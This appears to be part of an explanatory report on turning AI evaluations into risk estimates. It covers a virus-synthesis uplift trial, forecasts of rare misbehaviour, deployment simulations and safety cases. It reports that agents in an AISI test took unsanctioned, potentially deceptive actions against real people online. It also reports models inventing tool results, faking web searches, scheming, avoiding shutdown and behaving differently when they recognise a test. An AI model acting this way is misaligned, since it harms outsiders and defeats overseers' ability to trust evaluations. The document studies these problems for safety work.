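The trial ran from June to August 2025. The AI group could use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and received no technical guidance. They worked on five tasks that together modelled the laboratory work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The people who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

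The researchers chose the main outcome in advance: completion of all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) achieved this, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). Among individual tasks, the AI group had its largest advantage in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance. It was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions, but attendance could have depended on how well the work was going.

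Success rates don't show partial progress, so Hong and colleagues also recorded how far people got. For 21 of the 22 stages they tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the stage than of the group without AI. This suggests that AI helped, but the 21 results are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late stage has passed the earlier ones.

The participants' habits and the AI's errors may help explain why the AI's strong test scores led to little improvement in the laboratory. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to the AI. The AI also often gave wrong technical details for one of the harder tasks, which a beginner may not recognise. People who used AI more did not do better at cell culture, so more use alone would probably not have brought laboratory results into line with the test scores.

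### Why the main result does not show zero uplift

Only nine participants in the trial succeeded, so chance could have produced almost any modest difference between the groups. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, their group's success rate would have been 7.8%, higher than the internet group's. The AI group's actual success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

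Hong and colleagues chose the size of the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of participants would finish without AI and 40.4% with it, far more than actually did. Given how few succeeded, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. By a standard approximation, a trial would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, more than three times as many people as Active Site had.

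The researchers also combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit is the same as for the main result by coincidence.) They chose this analysis after the trial, when they knew that few people had finished, so it deserves less trust than the planned analysis, but it uses much more of the data.

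### A worked update

An analyst could use the estimate to update a risk model's parameter for how much AI multiplies a real attacker's chance of completing such a task. Ratios are easier to handle as logarithms, because a doubling and a halving are then equally far from no change. The prior in this example is normal on the log scale, centred on no uplift, with a standard deviation of 0.7. This puts about 68% probability on factors between 0.5 and 2.

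The interval from 0.74 to 2.62 runs from −0.30 to 0.96 on the log scale. A normal curve that fits it has its centre at 0.33, which is a factor of 1.39, and a standard deviation of 0.32. If the trial measured the parameter directly, the posterior mean would be

0.33 × 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.32²) ≈ 0.27

which is a factor of about 1.31. But attackers and their circumstances differ from the trial's. If the analyst gives the transfer error a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.7, the same equation used earlier for the fraud experiment gives

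0.33 × 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.7² + 0.32²) ≈ 0.15

or a factor of about 1.16.

| Evidence used | Central estimate | 95% range | Probability that AI at least triples success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior only | 1.00 | 0.25–3.9 | 5.8% |
| Trial, assuming no transfer error | 1.31 | 0.74–2.3 | 0.2% |
| Trial, with transfer error | 1.16 | 0.42–3.2 | 3.4% |

The central estimates are close, but the last column shows that the probability of a tripling depends heavily on whether the analyst allows for transfer error. Ignoring it would nearly rule out a tripling, while allowing for it would leave a tripling with more than half its original probability. This difference is important because high values matter most for a risk of mass deaths.

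The calculation simplifies a good deal. The interval is itself a posterior from a model with its own priors, so if it is treated as a likelihood, two priors affect the answer. The value of 0.7 is an assumption in both places. The factor of 1.42 also applies to only one task. Cubing it would give 2.9 for a sequence of three tasks, but the researchers' model gave only 1.32 for the core sequence, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35.

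The estimate also depends on which result the analyst uses. With the planned main outcome of 0.79, the estimate with transfer error would be about 0.92, a slight reduction in the chance of success. The normal curve fits that outcome poorly because there were so few successes, but the example shows that the trial alone does not establish whether the chance of success rises or falls.

### What separates the trial from a real attempt

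With a standard deviation of 0.7 for the transfer error, the real effect could be half or twice the trial's. Some of the main reasons for such a difference would make the real effect larger, and others would make it smaller.

| Difference | In the trial | In a real attempt | Possible effect on uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Mostly undergraduates, with four hours of AI training | Could be trained biologists or people with no science education | Unclear, since experts need less help but can judge AI's answers better |
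| Time | Eight weeks of half-day sessions | Could be much longer | Larger if people finish what AI helped them start, smaller if they would have learned anyway |
| Task | Separate tasks in an equipped laboratory | A whole project, including getting equipment and avoiding discovery | Larger or smaller, depending on how much AI helps with the missing parts |
| Motivation | Hourly pay and a bonus for completing the trial | A wish to cause harm | Unclear, since a determined person may persist with or without AI |
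| AI systems | Models from mid-2025 without safety classifiers | Newer models, usually with safeguards | Larger from better models, smaller from safeguards |

If the trial had found that uplift depended on experience, it might be possible to correct partly for the first difference, as with the trained and untrained clerks. Hong and colleagues checked this for cell culture and found no clear effect of earlier biology experience, reasoning ability or familiarity with AI. But the sample was small and almost everyone in it was a beginner, so the check provides little evidence about skilled attackers.

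Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. They also note that participants never had to combine the tasks into one project, so even those who succeeded had not shown that they could make a virus on their own.

### How forecasters revised their estimates

Before seeing the trial's results, the 77 forecasters whom Parry and colleagues questioned gave median predictions that 12% of participants would finish with the internet alone and 27% with AI. Virologists were the least accurate, predicting 30% and 40%, while superforecasters predicted 8% and 16%. The virologists may have found it hard to imagine how little a beginner knows, but there were only 17 of them, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

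Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters had also seen one another's forecasts, so the trial may not account for the whole change.

These forecasters lowered their estimates while the analyst in the worked example raised theirs, and both can be right because they started from different priors. The forecasters expected AI to multiply the success rate by about 2.25. If the analyst had centred the prior on that factor, the same data and transfer error would have lowered the estimate to about 1.8. A report that a trial "raised" or "lowered" someone's estimate of AI risk is therefore hard to interpret without the prior.

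Analysts can also use the trial to compare forecasters. Among the 15 who had predicted its results most accurately, the median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.18% before the trial and 0.10% after it. Giving their forecasts more weight would lower the overall estimate. But skill at predicting student performance in a laboratory may carry over only partly to predicting attacks, and one trial provides little evidence for ranking forecasters.

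Parry and colleagues also asked for conditional forecasts about a repeat of the trial with newer AI. If 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group finished, the median estimate of outbreak risk would be 0.7%, compared with 0.3% otherwise. In the forecasters' judgement, a fivefold gain in the laboratory would therefore roughly double the risk. These forecasts give a linking function from trial results to outbreaks, and the forecasters have presumably already allowed for the gap between students and attackers. An analyst should therefore enter the trial's own ratio into the function, because entering the 1.16 from the worked update would correct for that gap twice.

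### From a trial result to the risk of an epidemic

Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, had earlier tried to calculate this link step by step in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), which considers attacks by individuals or very small groups. He multiplies estimates of how many people have a given education, what share could make a virus, how many would get past defences, how many would try in a given year, how often an attack would grow into an epidemic and how many people would die.

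Righetti then supposes that a randomised trial shows AI enables an extra 10% of people with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics to make a virus as complex as influenza. He also supposes that a panel of experts judges that AI helps people produce "satisfactory" attack plans. He estimates that, without further safeguards, the annual probability of an epidemic from such an attack would rise from 0.15% to about 1.0%, and expected deaths from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

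The 90% ranges are wide, from 0.02% to 1.4% before and from 0.15% to 13% after. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave median estimates of 0.1% and 0.6%. Their agreement is modest support, because Righetti had chosen the structure whose parameters they filled in, and they could read his reasoning.

A laboratory trial could measure only some of the changes behind this sevenfold rise. It could show that the share of science graduates able to make the virus had risen from about 1% to 11%. But Righetti also assumes that the share of those graduates who would try each year doubles, from about 0.03 to 0.06 per million. No trial can measure that share, and if it stayed at 0.03 per million, these graduates would contribute half as much to the final risk.

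Righetti's increase looks much steeper than the one in the Forecasting Research Institute's first survey, which was only about fourfold if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. Much of the difference comes from the baselines. Righetti counts only attacks by lone individuals and very small groups, while the survey counted every human-caused epidemic, so the survey's baseline was twice as high. The absolute increases are close, at 0.85 percentage points in Righetti's calculation and 0.95 in the survey. This may be partly luck because the scenarios differ, but ratios are a poor way to compare risk models with different baselines.

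In the real trial, the AI group's success rate on the core sequence was 1.4 percentage points lower than the internet group's, with a 95% interval from about 10 points lower to 7 points higher. A gain of 10 points lies outside that interval, even though the tasks were easier than a complete project. The mid-2025 systems therefore probably did not reach Righetti's threshold for beginners with eight weeks to work. The result is less reassuring when measured as a ratio of success rates, because a small rise in percentage points can still be a large relative increase when few people succeed without AI.

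*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) covers self-spreading malicious programs, where analysts face a similar problem in estimating the chance of a disaster from a test of AI.

### Results about AI systems that have been replaced

Active Site finished its trial in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. During the eight-week trial, OpenAI and Anthropic released new models, which the participants could then use. Developers have since replaced the systems that the AI group mostly relied on, and no randomised laboratory trial of comparable size appears to have tested the systems released in 2026.

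The old result is still evidence, but the analyst has to decide how newer systems differ from those in the trial. In the worked update, the transfer error had a mean of zero. An analyst who expects current systems to give about 35% more uplift than those in the trial would add 0.3 to the result on the log scale, raising the estimate from 1.16 to about 1.33. An analyst who doesn't know whether current systems give more or less uplift would instead increase the standard deviation of the transfer error. Raising it from 0.7 to 1.0 lowers the estimate from 1.16 to about 1.11, closer to the prior, because the old trial counts for less.

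The record so far is discouraging for using higher scores on biology tests to estimate the improvement. The forecasters in the first survey expected AI to match the virologists on the test years later than it did, and those in the second expected it to help beginners in the laboratory far more than it did. An analyst who had raised the estimate of laboratory uplift in step with the test score would have overestimated it even more.

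After seeing the trial, the forecasters expected slow progress in the laboratory. Their median prediction was that 7% of the AI group would finish if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. A repeat with the same design would test those predictions and show how much laboratory uplift had changed as test scores rose. The internet group's result should go out of date more slowly than the AI group's, so the researchers could reuse it at reduced weight and assign more of the new participants to AI. They would still need many more participants than in 2025 if the success rate stayed near 7%.

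## Model misbehaviour: from test results to rates in use

Deliberately caused epidemics are too rare for counts to give a reliable rate, but AI developers keep records of what their systems write, so they can count misbehaviour such as giving dangerous instructions or falsely claiming to have finished a task. The parameter to estimate is the rate of misbehaviour per query. Before release, however, developers have only tests, which contain far fewer queries than the system will later answer.

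Suppose a system gives dangerous instructions once in a million queries. The chance of seeing this at least once in 10,000 test queries is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1%

A misbehaviour that occurs once in a million queries would happen about 1,000 times in a billion queries after release. If a model doesn't misbehave in 10,000 test queries, we can rule out only rates above about 300 per million, with 95% confidence. The formula is the same as for driverless cars that haven't had a fatal crash.

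### Forecasting failures that never appeared in a test

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from each test query by measuring how close the query came to producing the behaviour. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a query it refuses 99 times may still produce harmful instructions on the hundredth try. The query's elicitation probability is the probability that a reply to it shows the behaviour.

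Most of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. A test of 1,000 queries says something about the worst query in 1,000, but a developer expecting a million queries needs to know about the worst in a million. To extrapolate, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that a simple relation often holds for high scores:

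ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The slope a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting the share to 1/n then gives the score that one query in n exceeds:

ψₙ = −(ln n + b) / a

Each tenfold increase in n multiplies ln p by the same fraction. Suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁴, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻³. The exponent rises from −4 to −3, so the fraction is three-quarters, and the next three tenfold increases give exponents of −2.25, −1.69 and −1.27.

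| Share of queries | Elicitation probability exceeded | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.01% | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.56% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.1% | Forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 5.4% | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a language model write 100,000 queries per substance, then used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), so some missed by much more. A simpler method, fitting a normal curve to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also forecast too low a probability, making the model look safer than it was,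 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method.

They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful output when the system answers each of n queries once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The chance that at least one query produces the misbehaviour can be high even if each query is very unlikely to. With 100,000 queries that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance, the chance of at least one occurrence is about 63%. Forecasts made from 1,000 test queries for up to 500,000 later queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

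Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence. This is quick to compute but misses replies that give the same instructions in different words. In a smaller check, the researchers sampled whole replies and looked for a revealing keyword. They correctly predicted 75% of the time whether any query would produce the keyword in more than half of its replies.

In another experiment, the researchers forecast how often a system would choose misaligned options, such as avoiding a shutdown, in multiple-choice questions. They varied the system's standing instructions instead of the queries. Their forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 on average, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method. A system's answers to multiple-choice questions may differ from what it does when it can act freely.

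The method assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, so it addresses the small size of a test but not its transfer error. If attackers invent better prompts after release, the line will have been fitted to the wrong queries. The experiments extrapolated by at most about three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would require six.

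### Replaying real conversations with a new system

Evaluators can make test queries resemble later use by taking them from earlier use. In December 2025, OpenAI described evaluations built from real users' conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) refined some of that work's categories of misbehaviour, then compared predicted rates of misbehaviour with the rates OpenAI observed after release.

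To forecast how often a new AI system will misbehave in use, researchers take recent conversations, cut each one off after a random user message and have the new system write the next reply. Another AI system, the grader, labels each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast for that kind of misbehaviour. After release, the same grader labels real replies from the new system, so the forecast and the rate in use are directly comparable.

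The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, including 700,000 with GPT-5.4. The researchers removed identifying details and used only conversations from users who allowed it. They excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files, so the rates don't describe all of OpenAI's traffic.

The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies. The error is the larger of the forecast and observed rates divided by the smaller.

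| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0× |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04× |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7× |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning indicates is untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× |
| Supporting extremist causes | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5× |
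| Presenting a calculation as a web search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5. When a rate changed by at least half between releases, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time.

Assuming that rates won't change between models is a harder baseline to beat. The simulation predicted GPT-5.4's observed rates more closely than GPT-5.2's observed rates did in 11 of 20 categories. But it did slightly worse on the measure that Williams and colleagues had chosen in advance, the average likelihood that the forecasts gave to the observed counts. Rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5 in 11 categories, and the simulation was closer in eight of those and in three of the other nine. A developer can't know before release which categories will change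 that much, so it can't use the simulation only for those.

The team registered forecasts before GPT-5.4's release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones after the release, all before anyone on the team had looked at the results used to check them. The study is therefore a fair test of the revised method, but the new forecasts did not yet exist when OpenAI decided to release the system. The forecasts for earlier releases were retrospective.

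### Using past errors to judge the next forecast

These comparisons pair test results with real outcomes, data that most AI risk models lack. A developer can use them to put a range around the next forecast. If the errors followed a normal curve on a logarithmic scale, a median error of a factor of 1.5 would place 95% of observed rates within a factor of about 3.3 of the forecast. A forecast of 20 cases per 100,000 would then have a range of roughly 6 to 65.

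That range would be too narrow. Under such a curve, a 21-fold error would occur less than once in a million forecasts, but Williams and colleagues found one among 60 forecasts for three releases. Large errors are evidently more common than the curve implies, and they matter most when a forecast is supposed to show that a dangerous behaviour is rare. The 60 forecasts also all used the same simulation method, so they provide less evidence than 60 independent checks would.

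To find the source of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own production conversations. The users' messages were then identical to those in production, so any difference from the observed rates had to come from the simulated environment, such as search tools that behaved differently. Replaying GPT-5.2's conversations instead showed how much the change in usage mattered. Most of the largest errors came from the simulated environment. If it had matched the real one perfectly, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

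Much of this transfer error is therefore an engineering fault that OpenAI can repair. The team suspects that the main cause was a difference between the software it used to sample replies and the software that serves customers, and reports that it has since fixed this. Past errors are now a poorer guide to future ones, which will presumably be smaller, though only another comparison after release can show by how much.

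A developer can also correct for a bias that stays the same from one release to the next. The simulation estimated GPT-5.2's harassment rate at 37.6 per 100,000 replies, but the observed rate was 56.0. Multiplying the GPT-5.4 forecast by the same ratio raises it from 36.5 to about 54, much closer to the observed 63.4. But the same correction would have made the forecasts for sexual content and non-violent wrongdoing worse, so the bias is not stable enough to correct this way in every category.

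Comparing the forecast rate with the observed rate cannot reveal an error in the grader used for both. If the grader misses half of all harassment, both rates will be half the true rate and will still agree. The graders also use the systems' written reasoning to identify some kinds of deception, which works only while that reasoning is legible and honest.

Observed rates also changed during the life of a single release, typically by more than they did from one release to the next. OpenAI updates the systems' standing instructions during that time, which may account for some of this variation. Williams and colleagues suggest using only the most recent conversations for forecasts.

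### What the simulation cannot reach

Replaying conversations can also reveal kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had thought to test for. The fake web searches first appeared in GPT-5.1, and an automated search of the simulated replies would have found them before that system's release. For GPT-5.4, a search of production conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. Assuming the search notices anything that appears at least ten times, the team concludes that no new kind occurred in more than about 3 in 100,000 conversations. Even if that is right, a behaviour just below the limit could occur almost 30,000 times in a billion conversations.

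OpenAI reports that the method can measure misbehaviour only down to a rate of about one in 200,000 messages. For rarer misbehaviour, developers need targeted tests or the kind of extrapolation that Jones and colleagues propose. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for the oversampling.

Simulation is harder for agents, systems that carry out long tasks with tools, because a new system must not send real emails or delete real files during a test. The researchers had another language model imitate the tools' responses, with access to the original session, a copy of the code and examples of past responses. They then had a language model guess which of two sessions was real. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance, compared with 11.6% when the imitator lacked this extra information.

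OpenAI has since used simulated agent work to assess a major release. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a forecast of how the two models' rates will compare in internal coding work, which may not resemble what outside customers ask for.

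Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's conversations, but they can replay public ones. Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024. The resulting estimates of misbehaviour rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent production data. Replaying WildChat conversations also correctly predicted which of two systems would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, which is better than chance but weak evidence for choosing between them.

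Not all misbehaviour leads to harm. In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI expects fewer violations in the finished product than in its forecasts, because the forecasts leave out the other safeguards around the model. To estimate harm, a risk model would also need the share of bad replies that get past those safeguards, and the share of those that someone acts on.

### Systems that recognise a test

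Using real conversations may also reduce evaluation awareness, which can bias a measured rate in either direction. If a system recognises a share a of the test cases, misbehaves at rate s in those cases and at rate u in the others, then

measured rate = a × s + (1 − a) × u

Suppose a system recognises 90% of test cases as tests, and the measured rate of misbehaviour across all cases is 1%. If it never misbehaves when it recognises a test, then u, its rate in the unrecognised cases, is 10%, and the measured rate is a tenth of the rate in real use. But the system may instead misbehave more when it recognises a test, because it takes the test for a game in which nobody can get hurt. If it misbehaves in 1.1% of the recognised cases and 0.1% of the others, the measured rate is again 1%, but that is ten times the rate in real use. Running more test cases would make the 1% estimate more precise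 but would not show which of these is happening.

Williams and colleagues estimated how recognisable tests are by asking GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work as real use or a test. It classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of the simulated conversations and at least 98.9% of the records from every traditional evaluation they tried. They also looked for statements in GPT-5.2's reasoning that someone was testing its alignment, which appeared in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases in two groups of alignment tests.

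These figures measure different things. A system that can identify a test when asked may not have considered the question while working. A system may also recognise a test without writing this down, so statements in its reasoning give only a lower limit on how often it recognises tests. Neither figure is enough to estimate s or u. For that, an analyst would have to know in which cases the system believed it was in a test, and what it would have done without that belief.

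OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for hidden misbehaviour, found more of this awareness in GPT-6 Astra than before. The news site Transformer quotes Apollo's conclusion that low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" about whether the system is aligned. According to its system card, Astra is also better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which makes that reasoning less useful as a check.

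Apollo's conclusion amounts to a claim about likelihoods. Suppose an analyst thinks a system is equally likely to behave well everywhere or only in tests. If the first kind of system would pass a test 99% of the time and the second kind 95% of the time, a pass raises the probability of good behaviour everywhere from 50% to 51%. If the test were realistic enough that the second kind would pass only half the time, a pass would raise that probability to 66%.

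Some researchers try to change a system's belief about whether it is being tested and observe the effect. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* took 371 role-playing items, rewrote the prompts to look more like real use while keeping their meaning, and compared a system's answers to the two versions. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* instead changed the network's internal signals. It trained a language model to write code in a slightly different style during tests, then added a fixed pattern of numbers to those signals, which made the model use its ordinary style in a test. The researchers had created the difference themselves, so they could check that the method removed it. The same check cannot be done on a commercial system, because nobody knows in advance how it would behave outside a test.

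Hiding the signs of a test may still not be enough, because a system could pass without recognising the test. It could behave well by default and misbehave only when it was confident that its actions had real consequences.

### Ten runs out of 122

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave seven AI systems a hard task on simulated computer networks. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet directed at real people or organisations. The most serious attempts failed, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

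Ten out of 122 is 8.2%, but this number depends heavily on which systems AISI tested and how often.

| System | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five others | 44 | 0 | 0% |

If AISI had used only Mythos 5, the overall share would probably have been more than twice as high. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left accounts and other material online that later agents found and used. A standard 95% interval for the 8.2% figure is about 4% to 15%, which is too narrow because it assumes independent runs.

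The conditions were unusual by design. To measure the most the systems could do, AISI gave them open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet against outsiders. In some runs, mistakes in the instructions led the agent to believe the task had no permitted solution, but agents also broke the limits in some runs with correct instructions. AISI could not establish when the agents understood that their actions were real, so it is unknown whether any awareness of being evaluated made misbehaviour more or less likely.

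The 8.2% therefore describes these systems on this task with these safeguards off. To get a rate for ordinary use, an analyst would need at least

share of real tasks like this one × rate on such tasks with safeguards on

plus the contribution of every other kind of task. If one real task in 100,000 were like AISI's, and safeguards stopped nine-tenths of the unsanctioned actions, the result would be about 0.08 per million tasks. AISI measured neither of those two numbers. It states that it cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is in other settings, and that there is no clear sign of similar activity outside tests.

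The runs still justify changing the structure of risk models. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI called the main sequence its clearest example of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions. A model that assumed such behaviour happens only when a person asks for it now needs a path where nobody does. It also needs a path for harm during testing. Developers' own incidents in 2026 showed that risk too.

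### Training against the test

Once developers find a misbehaviour, they usually train the system not to repeat it. This can reduce the risk but also make the test less informative. Suppose a system has ten separate faults, each causing one bad reply per 100,000, and a test covers five of them. Before any repair, the developer could estimate the total rate by doubling the rate from the tested faults. If training removes exactly those five, the tested rate and the doubled estimate both fall to zero, but the system still gives five bad replies per 100,000.

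Training may also remove faults that the test did not cover. OpenAI paused internal use of one long-running agent system after incidents, then built evaluations from the failures it had observed. OpenAI reports that improving on these evaluations led to safer behaviour in production. This is evidence that the improvement carried over to production to some extent, but it does not show that the effect was as large there as on the evaluations.

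OpenAI's forecasting study shows how far test results can diverge from rates in use. Its standard safety tests use prompts on which earlier systems had misbehaved. GPT-5.2 failed 7.7% of the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, and GPT-5.4 failed none. In production, the rate of this misbehaviour fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000 replies. Williams and colleagues fitted a function linking test scores to production rates in earlier releases. It predicted a rate of 0.7 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, about a sixteenth of the actual rate. The study doesn't establish whether training on similar prompts caused the gap.

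The choice of prompts could produce such a gap even without any training. Suppose two systems each fail on 1% of all prompts, and their failures are unrelated. On a test built from the older system's failures, the older system would fail nearly 100% of the time and the newer one about 1%, although they are equally safe. OpenAI warns in its GPT-5.4 system card that error rates on these prompts don't represent those in average production traffic.

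Deception also makes test results harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes tests, made with Apollo Research, for systems that appear aligned while pursuing another goal, and an early method for reducing this behaviour. If a system schemes less often in tests after the method is applied, it may have stopped scheming or become better at recognising the tests. The result is about equally likely either way, so an analyst needs evidence from settings the system would not recognise as tests.

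A common remedy is to keep some tests out of training. For GPT-6 Astra, half the prompts in OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests came from an automated attacker that had not supplied any training data. Suppose a system's failure rate falls from 20% to 1% on prompts like those in training, but only from 20% to 8% on prompts from an attacker kept out of training. The 8% is the better starting point for estimating how often new attackers could succeed. It may still be too low, since real attackers may differ more from the training attacker than the test attacker does.

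OpenAI revised Astra's system card six days after publication to specify which alignment evaluations it had built after training. OpenAI also added that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. Even a test kept out of training becomes less informative when developers use it to choose between versions of a system. If they train several versions and release the one with the best score, that score will tend to be better than the system's true performance.

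## Safety cases that are recalculated during deployment

A developer that releases an AI system based on test results can explain its reasoning in a safety case. Touzet and colleagues warned against using a safety case in place of a risk model, but a safety case can also contain a risk model. A central claim is then that expected harm stays below a set limit, and the risk model's output is the evidence for it. If the developer recalculates that output with new evidence during deployment, it may find that the claim no longer holds.

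### Claims that monitoring can disprove

Britain's nuclear industry began formally using safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Engineers start a safety case when they start designing a system and revise it until they retire the system, much as they keep a reactor's risk assessment up to date. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan and colleagues, 2024) was an early proposal to update safety cases for the most capable AI systems.

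A developer can make a claim checkable by linking it to a quantity the developer monitors and setting a limit in advance. Suppose a safety case includes the claim that the developer repairs any serious weakness in its safeguards within 30 days. A single repair that takes 45 days disproves the claim. The developer then has to review every conclusion that depended on it, even if nobody was hurt.

Staying within the limit is weaker evidence. Completing ten out of ten repairs on time would rule out only failure rates above about 26%, at the 95% confidence level. Some claims, such as the claim that a test resembles real use, also have no obvious number to monitor, so a safety case can be wrong while every monitored quantity looks normal.

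### From red-team hours to expected harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) includes a risk model in a safety case for a hypothetical AI assistant. Without safeguards, the assistant could help novices cause some kind of large-scale harm. The paper defines a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt to cause the harm as more than two weeks of work. The safety case's main claim is that the assistant increases expected yearly harm by no more than a threshold amount.

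That claim rests on three others: that the assistant could raise the risk above the threshold through only one route, that the added risk on this route stays below the threshold while the safeguards work and the developer follows its policies, and that the developer will keep the safeguards in place. The uplift model, which has seven inputs, supports the second claim.

| Input | Meaning | Source |
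|---|---|---|
| a | Attempts per year | Expert judgement |
| D | Harm per successful attempt | Expert judgement |
| f(t) | How long people are willing to keep trying | Expert judgement |
| p_none(t) | Chance of success after time t without the assistant | Expert judgement |
| p_pre(t) | The same chance with an assistant that has no safeguards | Experts, using tests of dangerous capabilities |
| Q | Harmful requests a novice would make per unit of time | Experts, using the same tests |
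| E(r) | Extra time that safeguards add to r requests | Red team |

The red team tries to get the assistant to fulfil a fixed set of harmful requests despite its safeguards. The developer records how long each team member takes, adds time for safeguards it tests separately, such as account bans, and fits a smooth curve to the results.

The safeguards enter the calculation only as a delay. Without them, r requests take a time of r/Q. With them, the same progress takes longer, so the same chance of success comes later:

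p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Expected yearly harm is the usual product, with the chance of success averaged over how long people keep trying:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The developer calculates R with p_post and again with p_none. The difference is the uplift, which it compares with the threshold.

### A change in one input

In an invented example, 50 people make an attempt each year, and each success causes $100 million of harm. Later steps build on earlier ones, so the chance of success grows with the square of the time spent. After t months, this chance is 0.02% × t² without the assistant and 0.5% × t² with an assistant that has no safeguards. At first, the safeguards add two days to every day of useful work, so one month's progress takes three months. The developer has set the threshold at $20 million a year.

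| Time people are willing to spend | Share of people | No assistant | No safeguards | Two extra days per day | One extra day per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0.02% | 0.5% | 0.06% | 0.13% |
| 3 months | 30% | 0.18% | 4.5% | 0.5% | 1.13% |
| 6 months | 10% | 0.72% | 18% | 2% | 4.5% |
| Average chance of success | | 0.14% | 3.45% | 0.38% | 0.86% |
| Expected yearly harm | | $6.9 million | $172.5 million | $19.2 million | $43.1 million |
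| Uplift | | | $165.6 million | $12.3 million | $36.2 million |

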